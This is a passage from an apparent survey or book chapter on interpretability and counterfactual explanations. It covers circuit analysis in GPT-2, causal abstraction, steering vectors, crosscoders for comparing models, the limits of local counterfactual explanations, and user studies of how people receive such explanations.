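GPT-2 small contains something like the lower row. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A researcher whose only test was removing components could easily have concluded that the Name Movers hardly mattered.

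These backups also make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested for completeness by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model, which should do similar damage to both if the circuit is complete. The damage was similar for most sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the original 3.56. The whole model must therefore have other ways of finding the name.

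A single patched pair gives a local explanation of why the model predicted "Mary" in that sentence. Averaging over many pairs gives a more general explanation, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it holds only for prompts of the same kind. Even within one task, the average can mix different cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that circuits for individual indirect-object sentences fall into families, which suggests that some of the variation comes from the sentence templates.

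### Testing a claim about the whole algorithm

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests this by comparing the network with a proposed algorithm, one variable at a time. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory. The basic operation, called an interchange intervention, gives part of the network the activation it would have had on another input. Researchers then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

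Suppose the bank replaces the loan model with a neural network that makes the same decisions. Someone claims that the network doubles a person's savings and adds their income, and that a particular group of neurons represents the doubled savings. A researcher can test this by running the network on Ada, whose income is 40, and replacing the activations of those neurons with the ones they have for an applicant with an income of 10 and savings of 15. If the claim is right, the network should now compute 40 + 30 = 70 and approve the loan.

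This is a demanding test because, without the swap, the network refuses both applicants, with scores of 50 and 40. If the neurons held the applicant's whole score, the swap would replace the 50 with 40 and the network would still refuse.

Each swap tests the claim on one pair of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree, and it is evidence about the algorithm as a whole. A high accuracy supports the claim for the pairs tested, but *PLOT* (2026) points out that it does not prove an exact match. Because it is an average, it can also hide a pattern in the failures, such as all of them involving applicants with no savings. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for subsets of inputs on which the algorithm always predicts the result of a swap. This is closer to a group-wise explanation because it shows where the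 algorithm holds rather than how often.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so some methods learn which combination of them to swap. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the combination until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this approach to argue that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the months, with ordinary base-10 addition.

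A search for an algorithm inside a network can succeed merely because it is flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that for any network and any algorithm, some translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables makes the two match. The translation itself can do the computing attributed to the network. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which combine activations by weighted sums, but their conclusions then depend on the assumption that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception to this assumption in a pretrained large language model, but mentions small networks that clearly store information non-linearly.

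Causal abstraction also requires a complete candidate algorithm before the test begins. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) argues that this forces researchers to guess how the model works before studying it, and that it rules out tasks for which nobody can write the algorithm. For example, nobody has an algorithm for judging whether an essay is persuasive.

### When the copied activation is unrealistic

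An input counterfactual can describe a person who could hardly exist. Similarly, patching can put a network in a state that no real input produces, because the copied activation comes from one input and the activations around it come from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens often and with many methods. It can be harmless if the later layers process this state like an ordinary one, but it can also trigger behaviour that is not part of how the network normally works.

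For example, suppose the bank's network contains a spare connection from savings to the decision that is inactive for every real applicant. A patch might activate it and produce the output the algorithm predicts. The researcher would then conclude that the patched neurons normally carry information about savings, although the network's ordinary decisions never use that connection. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examined this kind of illusion in the indirect-object task, for patches that replace only part of an activation.

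Researchers disagree about how often a patch gives the right answer for the wrong reason, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). To test whether a detector catches such patches, the paper modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. The added pathways show which patches give the right answer for the wrong reason. The method is similar to planting a shortcut in an image classifier to see which explanations reveal it.

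### One direction for a property

Patching uses the difference between two activations for one pair. Averaging this difference over many pairs gives a difference direction, usually called a steering vector. Suppose a component produces two numbers, and the pairs differ in whether an answer flatters the user.

| Pair | Flattering answer | Plain answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, −1) |
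| 2 | (4, 5) | (1, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Average | | | (3, 0) |

The second number varies for reasons unrelated to flattery, and averaging cancels it out. The average leaves a direction that the pairs share. Adding this direction to the activations while the model runs should make the model flatter people more, and subtracting it should reduce the flattery. The difference for one pair is local, while the average is meant to represent flattery on any input.

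Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested whether steering vectors reliably change a model's behaviour, using 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour being tested. To make a steering vector, they averaged the differences between the model's activations for the two answers. They added this vector to the activations for new questions at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how fast the score of the answer showing the behaviour rose relative to the other as the strength increased. A negative slope means that the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

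Every behaviour had inputs with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost half the inputs did. The average slope would have hidden this, because it can be positive even when many individual slopes are negative.

The format of the questions is part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues had randomly assigned the wanted answer to "A" or "B" so that the vector would not just represent a letter. Even so, the model was much easier to steer for some behaviours when the wanted answer was "A", and for others when it was "B". Much of the variation remained unexplained. The two models tended to be hard to steer on the same datasets, which suggests that the behaviour, or how the questions presented it, mattered more than the model.

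The steering vectors usually still worked when the researchers changed the instructions in the prompt, but less well on average. They carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new instructions. This is a problem because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of methods for steering models and detecting concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each task involved 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, a language model rated whether each output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference directions were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained the concept, so a direction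 can help detect a concept well without being a good way to control it.

The contrasting texts in AxBench were also loosely matched. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model being tested wrote those without it, often for a different type of task. The average difference may therefore include GPT-4o mini's style as well as the concept. *CircuitSteer* (2026) shows how much the choice of contrast can matter in a related method, which uses contrasting prompts to select the internal features to steer. It used multiple-choice questions to find the features for sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B. When it replaced the contrasting questions with ordinary text from Wikipedia or the web, the resulting vector had no effect.

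AxBench also found that difference directions did better than sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of features without labels and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close to a standard form of fine-tuning on the same benchmark. Much of the autoencoders' earlier weakness may therefore have come from picking the wrong features.

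### Why this model and not its predecessor?

When we ask why the model refused Ada but approved Dan, we compare two inputs to one model. We can also ask why two models respond differently to the same input. This is useful when a developer has fine-tuned a model and wants to know what changed, including changes nobody thought to test for.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. It receives both models' activations for the same text and describes them with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has one strength, shared by the models, and a separate direction in each model:

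activation ≈ sum of (strength of feature × direction of feature in that model)

If a feature's direction has a length of 4 in both models, they use it equally. If the length is 4 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the original, the feature adds nothing to the description of the original, so fine-tuning appears to have created it. The features active on one text give a local account of how the models differ, and the full list of features gives a global account.

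Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these apparently new features were not new. The cause was a penalty in the training formula that keeps the description simple. For each feature, the penalty is the feature's strength times the sum of its two lengths. This penalty can make an existing feature look new in two ways.

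A feature that is weak in the original model may disappear from it completely. Suppose that the feature always has a strength of 1, that its true length is 4 in the fine-tuned model and 0.5 in the original, and that the crosscoder minimises

(true length − learned length)² + learned length

for each model. The best learned length is the true length minus 0.5, so it is 3.5 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the original. The feature now looks new, although the original model had it all along. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

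In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder records one concept twice. A shared feature with a length of 3 in each model adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with a length of 3 in only one of the models, also add 6. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and a single concept can appear as one feature that fine-tuning removed and another that it added.

To detect both faults, the researchers rescaled each apparently new feature to fit the original model's activations as well as possible, then compared the result with its fit to the fine-tuned model. The ratio of the first to the second should be close to 0 for a feature that is really new. On the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 crosscoder features that seemed to belong only to the chat model failed this test.

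They fixed this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text. Training then no longer pushes directions to shrink to zero, and recording a concept twice becomes wasteful because each copy takes one of a limited number of places. With this version, most of the features that looked specific to the chat model really were.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect the output. They added a set of features to the original model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the remaining gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. For roughly the first nine tokens of a reply, the features that the repaired crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model closed half of the gap, while the lowest-ranked ones closed 6%. With the original penalty, the ranking did not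 predict which features would close more of the gap. Using all the features of either crosscoder closed 78% of the gap at the start of a reply but only 59% over the whole reply, so the features still missed much of the difference between the two models.

Several of the features are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about personal experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false claims by the user or to particular kinds of request that the chat model refuses. But the crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or only changed when an existing concept becomes active.

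In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied the method to newer models with different designs, comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model. They had the opposite problem here, because a standard crosscoder tends to learn features that help describe both models and neglect those that belong to only one. They reserved part of the feature list for each model. In an artificial test with a known answer, this recovered more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive to one model.

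Qwen3 has a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored its answers on sensitive topics. A feature in GPT-OSS controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect.

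The design forces a reserved feature to have a length of zero in the other model, so the zero is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked this separately. They trained a linear translation between the two models' activations, used it to transfer each feature, and had a language model judge whether steering with the feature had the same effect in both models. Reserved features failed to transfer more often than features that a standard crosscoder had marked as exclusive. The check has the same weakness as causal abstraction, since a concept that the other model stores non-linearly would also fail to transfer.

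## What may one infer about a model from its counterfactuals?

Ada, a customer of the bank, knows only the model's output for her own record and an altered record that gets a different output. She can't copy activations from one run of the bank's network into another. She could easily conclude more from these two facts than they establish.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her with an income of 50. This is true of the loan model, but it could also be true of a much stranger one. The table shows both models' decisions for applicants with savings of 5.

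| Income | Loan model | Strange model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (Ada) | refused | refused |
| 44 | refused | approved |
| 47 | refused | refused |
| 50 (her counterfactual) | approved | approved |
| 55 | approved | refused |

At this level of savings, the strange model approves only incomes from 43 to 45 and from 49 to 51. Ada would have needed a rise of 3, but a rise of 15 would have left her without a loan. She can't tell from the explanation which of the two models the bank uses.

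### What counts as informative

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation tells its recipient anything new. They begin with a class of functions that might contain the model, such as all linear functions or all differentiable ones (those with a definite slope at every point). Knowing Ada's output narrows this class to the functions that give her that output. The explanation narrows it further, to the functions for which the explanation is also correct. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the remaining set less complex, not just smaller.

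Their measure of complexity is how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n applicants at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse), and look for the function f in the set with the highest value of

(label₁ × f(applicant₁) + … + labelₙ × f(applicantₙ)) / n

The Rademacher complexity is the average of this highest value over all possible draws. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, it is 1 for a set that can fit any labels perfectly and 0 for a set with only one function, because a single function agrees with random labels only by chance.

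Suppose Ada knows that the model approves everyone whose income plus twice their savings reaches some threshold, but doesn't know the threshold. She scores 50 and was refused, so the threshold is above 50. Her counterfactual scores 60 and would be approved, so the threshold is at most 60, and the model must approve everyone who scores 60 or more. Before she had the explanation, she couldn't rule out a threshold above 62, which would mean refusal for someone who scores 62. Now she can, so the counterfactual is informative.

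If she knows only that the model is a differentiable function, the same counterfactual is uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove this for every such model, every applicant and every number of random labels. The result also holds for continuous functions and for decision trees of unlimited depth.

The proof relies on the fact that a smooth function can pass through any finite number of points. For example, if three random applicants have savings of 5 and incomes of 49.9, 50.1 and 70, and all are labelled "refuse", one smooth function fits these labels, and another fits them equally well but also rises to an approval in a narrow spike at 50. A random draw practically never includes Ada's exact counterfactual, so some function can fit both the random labels and the counterfactual. The set of functions consistent with the explanation is therefore just as flexible as the original set.

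Adding more counterfactuals doesn't solve the problem, because a smooth function can fit the new points too. Three counterfactuals were once enough to recover the loan model's rule, but only for someone who already knew its decision boundary was a straight line.

Günther and colleagues conclude that one can't deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless a developer adds some assurance about the model or the explanation. This conclusion is stronger than what they prove. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would have approved Ada if only the sex on her record had been different. They would count this explanation as uninformative, but it proves that the model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently, which is what someone investigating discrimination wants to know.

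The measure also gives an odd result for rules with exceptions. A rule that holds for 99% of the applicants it covers is uninformative by this measure for trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can fit the random labels within the remaining 1%. But a randomly chosen applicant covered by the rule still has a 99% chance of getting the output the rule predicts.

Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They reply that the methods themselves examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that one can't judge a method from each explanation in isolation. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to generalise from a counterfactual, but it doesn't affect what a counterfactual shows about the two inputs it compares. Without further assumptions, a counterfactual can prove that a feature matters somewhere, but it can't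 show what the model does with any other input.

### Guarantees that cover a region

The proof no longer works if an explanation covers a whole region, because random applicants can then fall inside it. A guarantee that no other counterfactual is closer covers such a region. Ada's nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance has an income of 42 and savings of 9, about 4.5 away from her. If the bank can prove this, she knows that the model refuses everyone closer to her than that. This rules out the strange model, which approves an income of 44, but she still doesn't know what happens at an income of 55.

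Günther and colleagues call such a counterfactual strong, and show that it is informative even if the model could be any differentiable function. They call a counterfactual without this guarantee weak, and think that practical methods produce only weak ones. That is true of gradient searches, but the solver used by Karimi, Barthe and colleagues does provide a guarantee of this kind, because it proves that no valid counterfactual exists within a given distance.

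A weak counterfactual can also be informative if its recipient knows enough about the model. For example, a decision tree with at most three questions on any path has at most eight leaves. Ada's record and her counterfactual get different decisions, so they must be in different leaves. At most six other leaves remain to fit everyone else, compared with seven if only Ada's record were known.

Another way is to limit how fast the model's score can change. In the loan model, the score changes by at most 2.24 per unit of Euclidean distance. An applicant with an income of 55 and savings of 5 scores 65, which is 5 above the threshold, so the model must approve everyone within about 2.2 units (5/2.24) of that profile. The counterfactual with an income of 50 is exactly on the threshold, so it guarantees nothing about its neighbours. A search for the closest counterfactual therefore tends to find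 one with a very small guaranteed region.

### Is it enough to restrict the kind of model?

The theorem concerns arbitrary differentiable functions, but the models banks use are more restricted. A trained network has a fixed size and fixed weights, and there is usually a limit on how fast its output can change. The theorem might therefore seem irrelevant to real models.

However, the limit may be so high that the guaranteed region is smaller than any real difference between two people. A counterfactual may also reveal little about a decision tree. A tree with up to ten questions on each path can have 1,024 leaves, and Ada learns about only one of them from a counterfactual. The counterfactual still counts as informative because the definition requires only that complexity fall, however slightly. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a way to measure the amount of information is still needed.

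Ordinary models can also behave rather like the strange one. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show a random forest of 20 trees, trained on census data to predict whether someone has a high income. A counterfactual with longer working hours gets the desired prediction, but the prediction changes back if the hours increase further. They accept that a bank may be unlikely to use such a model for loans, but point out that an applicant can't assume this.

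A useful restriction for a lender would be that more income or savings never turns an approval into a refusal. If Ada knew that this held for the whole model, she could infer from her counterfactual that everyone with an income of at least 50 and savings of at least 5 would be approved. That covers a large region, and she probably assumed it already. The bank could still use a complicated model under this restriction.

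So a restriction answers the objection if it covers changes people might really make, and if the bank can prove that its model satisfies the restriction and tells the applicant about it. The proof is easy for the loan model but much harder for a large network that nobody designed to satisfy such a restriction, because the bank would have to prove a claim about every input.

### Publishing the guarantees with the explanation

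In the 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues propose Explanation Cards, which would require the provider to publish each explanation with a description of where it holds. This would be a weaker requirement than a guarantee about the whole model.

Their example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she applies again. Her plan depends on two assumptions:

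- Monotonicity: the bank would still approve her with a balance above $14,000 or a higher income.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the bank would still approve her if other features changed a little, such as her age.

She might also assume stability around the input, meaning that the bank refuses people similar to her and would approve them with the same increase.

A counterfactual is stable if there is a box around it, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, inside which the model always gives the desired output. Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative, even if the model could be any continuous function. Monotonicity in one feature, starting from the counterfactual, is not enough to make it informative, because it covers only a line and a random applicant practically never falls exactly on that line.

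A very small box would satisfy the theorem but be useless, so the card has to state the box's limits. One of their cards is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to save 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, this remains valid if she saves more, moves to different housing or takes on other credit, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, a condition she would be unlikely to guess. The card also states that the decision may change if her job or number of dependants changes.

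For a decision tree, the box is easy to find. Each question on the path to a leaf sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits describe the inputs that reach that leaf. But a neighbouring leaf may give the same output, so the box can be smaller than the full region of inputs with that output. In another example, the advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, and it "remains valid as long as" the person's education doesn't exceed a master's. The method has established only that its guarantee doesn't extend to a doctorate, but a reader could easily conclude that a doctorate would undo the result.

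Both cards for counterfactuals describe decision trees. A neural network has no leaves from which to read off a box, and checking a proposed box means ruling out exceptions among all the inputs inside it. Testing a few thousand of those inputs would give useful evidence, but not the guarantee that the theorem assumes.

The proposal also has a legal purpose. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. The 2025 paper expresses doubt that current local explanations are suitable for this, and the 2026 paper suggests that organisations could use cards as a starting point.

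### The same search finds adversarial examples

A search for a counterfactual, like a typical search for an adversarial example, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's output. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent. If the same program produces both, one can fairly ask why its result should be treated as an explanation.

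Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that a model must misclassify an adversarial example, but may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly. He also thinks the two differ in how close the altered input must be to the original.

This distinction is easier to apply to a photograph than to Ada's case. Anyone can see that a slightly altered zebra is still a zebra, but whether the model would be wrong to approve Ada with an income of 50 depends on whether she would then repay the loan, which nobody can observe.

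Even an adversarial example gives true information about the model. If a network approved Ada after her income rose from 40 to 40.01, she would learn that its decision was fragile, and she could reasonably complain about it. But she would be wrong to conclude that income was an important reason for the refusal, or that a slightly larger rise would also work. Such cases are useful for testing the network, but people who want advice need a method that avoids them.

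The usual remedy is to look for plausible counterfactuals or to train a more robust model. Robustness also makes a weak counterfactual informative, because if small changes can't flip a model's output, the output at one point is evidence about the outputs at nearby points. Günther and colleagues link this to earlier findings that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers are often noisy, while people can frequently interpret those of robust ones. They also cite work on classifiers with low curvature and high accuracy, so restricting a model in this way need not make it much less accurate.

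### Approvals with no evidence behind them

Suppose the bank trained the strange model on past applicants, none of whom had an income between 43 and 45 and savings of about 5. The model's approvals in that range would be an accident of training. "With an income of 44, you would have been approved" would be a valid counterfactual, but it wouldn't reflect anything the model had learned from a successful applicant.

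Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that does not cross the decision boundary links it to a training example that the model correctly assigns to the same class. The approvals from 43 to 45 would be unjustified if refusals surrounded them.

To estimate how common this is, they sampled points around each input, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They then tried to link every sampled counterfactual to such an example by a chain of short steps, all with the same output. If a chain left the sampled area, they extended the search outwards.

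They also tested three search methods on inputs where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The last column gives the lowest and highest results among the three.

| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified | Justified results from the three methods at high-risk inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
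| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 27% | 94–98% |

On a fourth dataset, of iris flowers, two of the methods returned justified counterfactuals only 63% of the time. On the recidivism data, however, each method returned unjustified counterfactuals in at most 6% of cases, even though at least 25% of the counterfactuals near those inputs were unjustified and no method had a rule for avoiding them. Laugel and colleagues suggest that some methods do better because they allow a greater distance from the input in order to get a more confident prediction or change fewer features.

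For now, they recommend using training examples to find counterfactuals, but an outside auditor may not have the data. Some models, such as logistic regression, have no unjustified counterfactuals. The loan model has none either, provided it correctly approves at least one training example, because all the profiles it approves form a single region.

Justification is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. The path may run through a long, narrow region of profiles that nobody has, and early experiments by Laugel and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are also justified in this sense. FACE is stricter because it looks for a path through the recorded cases of real people.

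An unjustified counterfactual is still correct about the model. If Ada reached an income of 44 while the strange model was in use, she would get her loan. That income might no longer be enough after the bank retrained the model, and she shouldn't take the counterfactual as a sign that people with her profile usually repay. These limits don't mean that she should never be told about it.

### Models trained to pass an audit

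Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a developer can also produce misleading patterns on purpose. The developer trains a model so that a counterfactual search starting from people's real records finds changes of similar size for two groups to get a favourable decision. If the search starts from slightly altered records, it finds much smaller changes that would be enough for one of the groups.

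In an invented example, the search might find that everyone needs to earn 10 more to get a loan. But if men add 0.1 to their stated income before the search starts, it finds that they need only 2 more. An audit of recourse bias on the real records would find no difference between men and women, even though men who knew the trick could get a loan much more easily.

The trick works only because the search can miss the nearest counterfactual. If nothing within 10 of a man's record gets him approved, then nothing within 9.9 of a record 0.1 away can be approved either. A small change to the starting record can therefore change the distance to the nearest counterfactual only slightly. When a model is too large for an exact search, one that always finds the nearest counterfactual, an auditor can start from many altered records, which makes the trick harder to hide but can't rule it out.

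An Explanation Card wouldn't necessarily reveal the trick. Its guarantee that earning 10 more works for every similar applicant could be true and still leave out that a smaller change works for men. To rule this out, the card would also need a guarantee that no smaller change works.

Someone would also have to check the card's claims. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor, or a group of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for inconsistencies. It proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes. Such a group could disprove a card by finding one refused applicant inside a box of guaranteed approvals, but if the box is small, few members will fall inside it.

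*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader case, on legal, philosophical and technical grounds, against relying on explanations that a provider generates after the decision. A bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it has a reason to choose a convenient explanation, unlike a developer debugging her own model.

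### Who chooses among the valid answers?

A bank can influence what Ada concludes without manipulating its model, by choosing which counterfactual to give her. It can truthfully tell her either to earn 10 more or to save 5 more. A bank that profits from deposits might prefer the second. A bank worried that its use of some feature would look bad could pick a counterfactual that leaves that feature unchanged.

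*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactuals with the main reasons that US credit laws require lenders to give for a refusal. Both highlight some features and withhold others, and the decision maker has the power to choose which. The paper also describes a paradox about autonomy. The explanation is supposed to help people make their own choices, but the lender would have to know a good deal about their lives to select the most helpful one.

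Giving several diverse counterfactuals, as DiCE does, reduces the lender's influence but doesn't remove it, because someone still sets the distance and the number of answers. One decision can have dozens of equally correct explanations, which is too many to list for an applicant, but an auditor could use the full list. A regulator could also fix the distance in advance so that lenders couldn't adjust it case by case. Ada could say before the search which changes are possible for her. This would reveal something about her circumstances, but she could decide how much.

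The choice also limits what she can infer from a feature's absence. "Save 5 more" doesn't mention income, although the loan model uses income in every decision. Similarly, a hundred counterfactuals that leave a person's sex unchanged don't prove that the model ignores it, though a single one that changes only sex proves that the model uses sex or something computed from it.

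## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

A correct counterfactual may still be no use to Ada. She might like it without learning anything, or learn something about the model that doesn't help her get a loan. Studies therefore need to measure three outcomes separately: whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the model better after seeing it, and whether they make better decisions. For a long time, few researchers measured any of them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

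### Predicting the model

Warren, Keane and Byrne tested 127 people using an invented app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. The app uses five features: units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender, and whether their stomach is full or empty. Participants guessed the app's output for 40 people. After each guess they saw the right answer, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. They all then guessed for another 40 people without any feedback. The table gives the share of correct guesses over both halves, and ratings of satisfaction and trust out of 40.

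| Group | What participants read | Correct | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If John had drunk 3 units instead of 5, he would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 5 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals helped people predict the app's output slightly, adding about four correct guesses out of 80 compared with no explanation. The paper gives an effect size (d) of 0.22 for this comparison, but its own averages and spreads imply nearly 0.6. The usual measure of such effects, d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The difference in accuracy between counterfactual and causal explanations was small enough to be due to chance.

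People's ratings of those two kinds differed much more, with a d of 0.76 for satisfaction and 0.88 for trust. But counterfactuals did not score significantly higher than no explanation on either rating, so the gap may be due more to the causal explanations being rather poor. Unlike the counterfactual, "Because he drank 5 units" doesn't give the reader a number of units that would have been acceptable.

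The type of feature also mattered. Whichever explanation they saw, people improved from the first half to the second at judging cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not cases that depended on units, weight or time. A feature with two possible values is presumably easier to learn than one with dozens. This would put Ada at a disadvantage, because income and savings are both of the harder kind.

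Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds two experiments, with 136 and 211 people. Together, the three experiments show that counterfactuals improved people's understanding and did slightly better than causal explanations.

Other researchers have found that explanations can increase people's satisfaction or trust without improving their understanding, or the reverse. According to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve participants' predictions. Wang and Yin found better predictions but no reliable rise in confidence or trust. The first result is more worrying because participants in van der Waa's study, which used a simulated app for people with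 diabetes, tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

How counterfactual explanations compare with causal ones also depends on whether anyone can change the relevant conditions. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared the two kinds with 17 participants, using six scenes set in smart buildings. In one scene, nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, and the two explanations differed only in wording.

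### Learning by trying again

Ada might apply for a loan twice in her life, but people use some systems repeatedly and can learn from each attempt. Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues study such learning with a game called Alien Zoo, in which players choose plants to feed a pack of aliens and try to make the pack grow. From time to time, players see a counterfactual about their earlier choices.

In one experiment, researchers varied whether counterfactuals were upward, describing a choice that would have led to a better result, or downward, describing one that would have led to a worse result. In an interview with the website AIhub, *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl reports that players who saw upward counterfactuals did best and those who saw a mixture performed somewhere in between. She thinks upward counterfactuals may have worked partly because they matched the players'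 goals, which made the players more satisfied and motivated.

A player can benefit by copying the suggested choice in the next round, without understanding the model any better. This helps if the aim is to do well at the task, but it doesn't show that the player could predict what the model would do with a choice nobody had suggested.

### What people like

CounterEval, a dataset by Marharyta Domnich and colleagues at the University of Tartu, contains ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations by 206 people. They rated several qualities, including how understandable, complete, fair and realistic each explanation was, and how much they trusted it. ERR Novaator's *Doktoritöö*, an Estonian news report on Domnich's thesis, says that realism and trust mattered most for overall satisfaction. Participants with a background in medicine or technology often preferred more detailed explanations, while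 others cared more about trust and simplicity.

These results support developers' efforts to make explanations plausible. But a satisfying explanation can leave out what people need to know. Few people could act on the explanation "You would have been approved if your record had said you were a man", but it would be evidence of discrimination.

Trust is also a rating, so its link with satisfaction shows only that two opinions are correlated. Participants in CounterEval did not have to predict a model's output or act on its advice. According to the report, language models could also imitate the human ratings with up to 85–90% accuracy. This would make it easy to tune explanations until people like them, but the ratings would not show whether the explanations had become more useful.

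### Making better decisions

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested whether counterfactuals help people get a better decision. Participants acted as career advisers to imaginary students whom a model had refused an internship. The model scored each student's level in four skills, and each course raised one skill by one level. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters. They had to get the student accepted quickly, because the student was struggling to pay rent.

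The refusal came with either a counterfactual, which showed one set of skill levels that would have got the student accepted, or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. Neither the model nor the explanation accounted for when the courses ran, just as a bank's model might not account for the child Ada has to look after.

Among 100 participants, 78.5% of applications succeeded with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, but the successful plans differed in how long they took.

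| Course timetable | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual's courses fit into two semesters | 2.00 semesters | 2.08 semesters |
| They take three, but another successful plan takes two | 2.90 semesters | 2.47 semesters |

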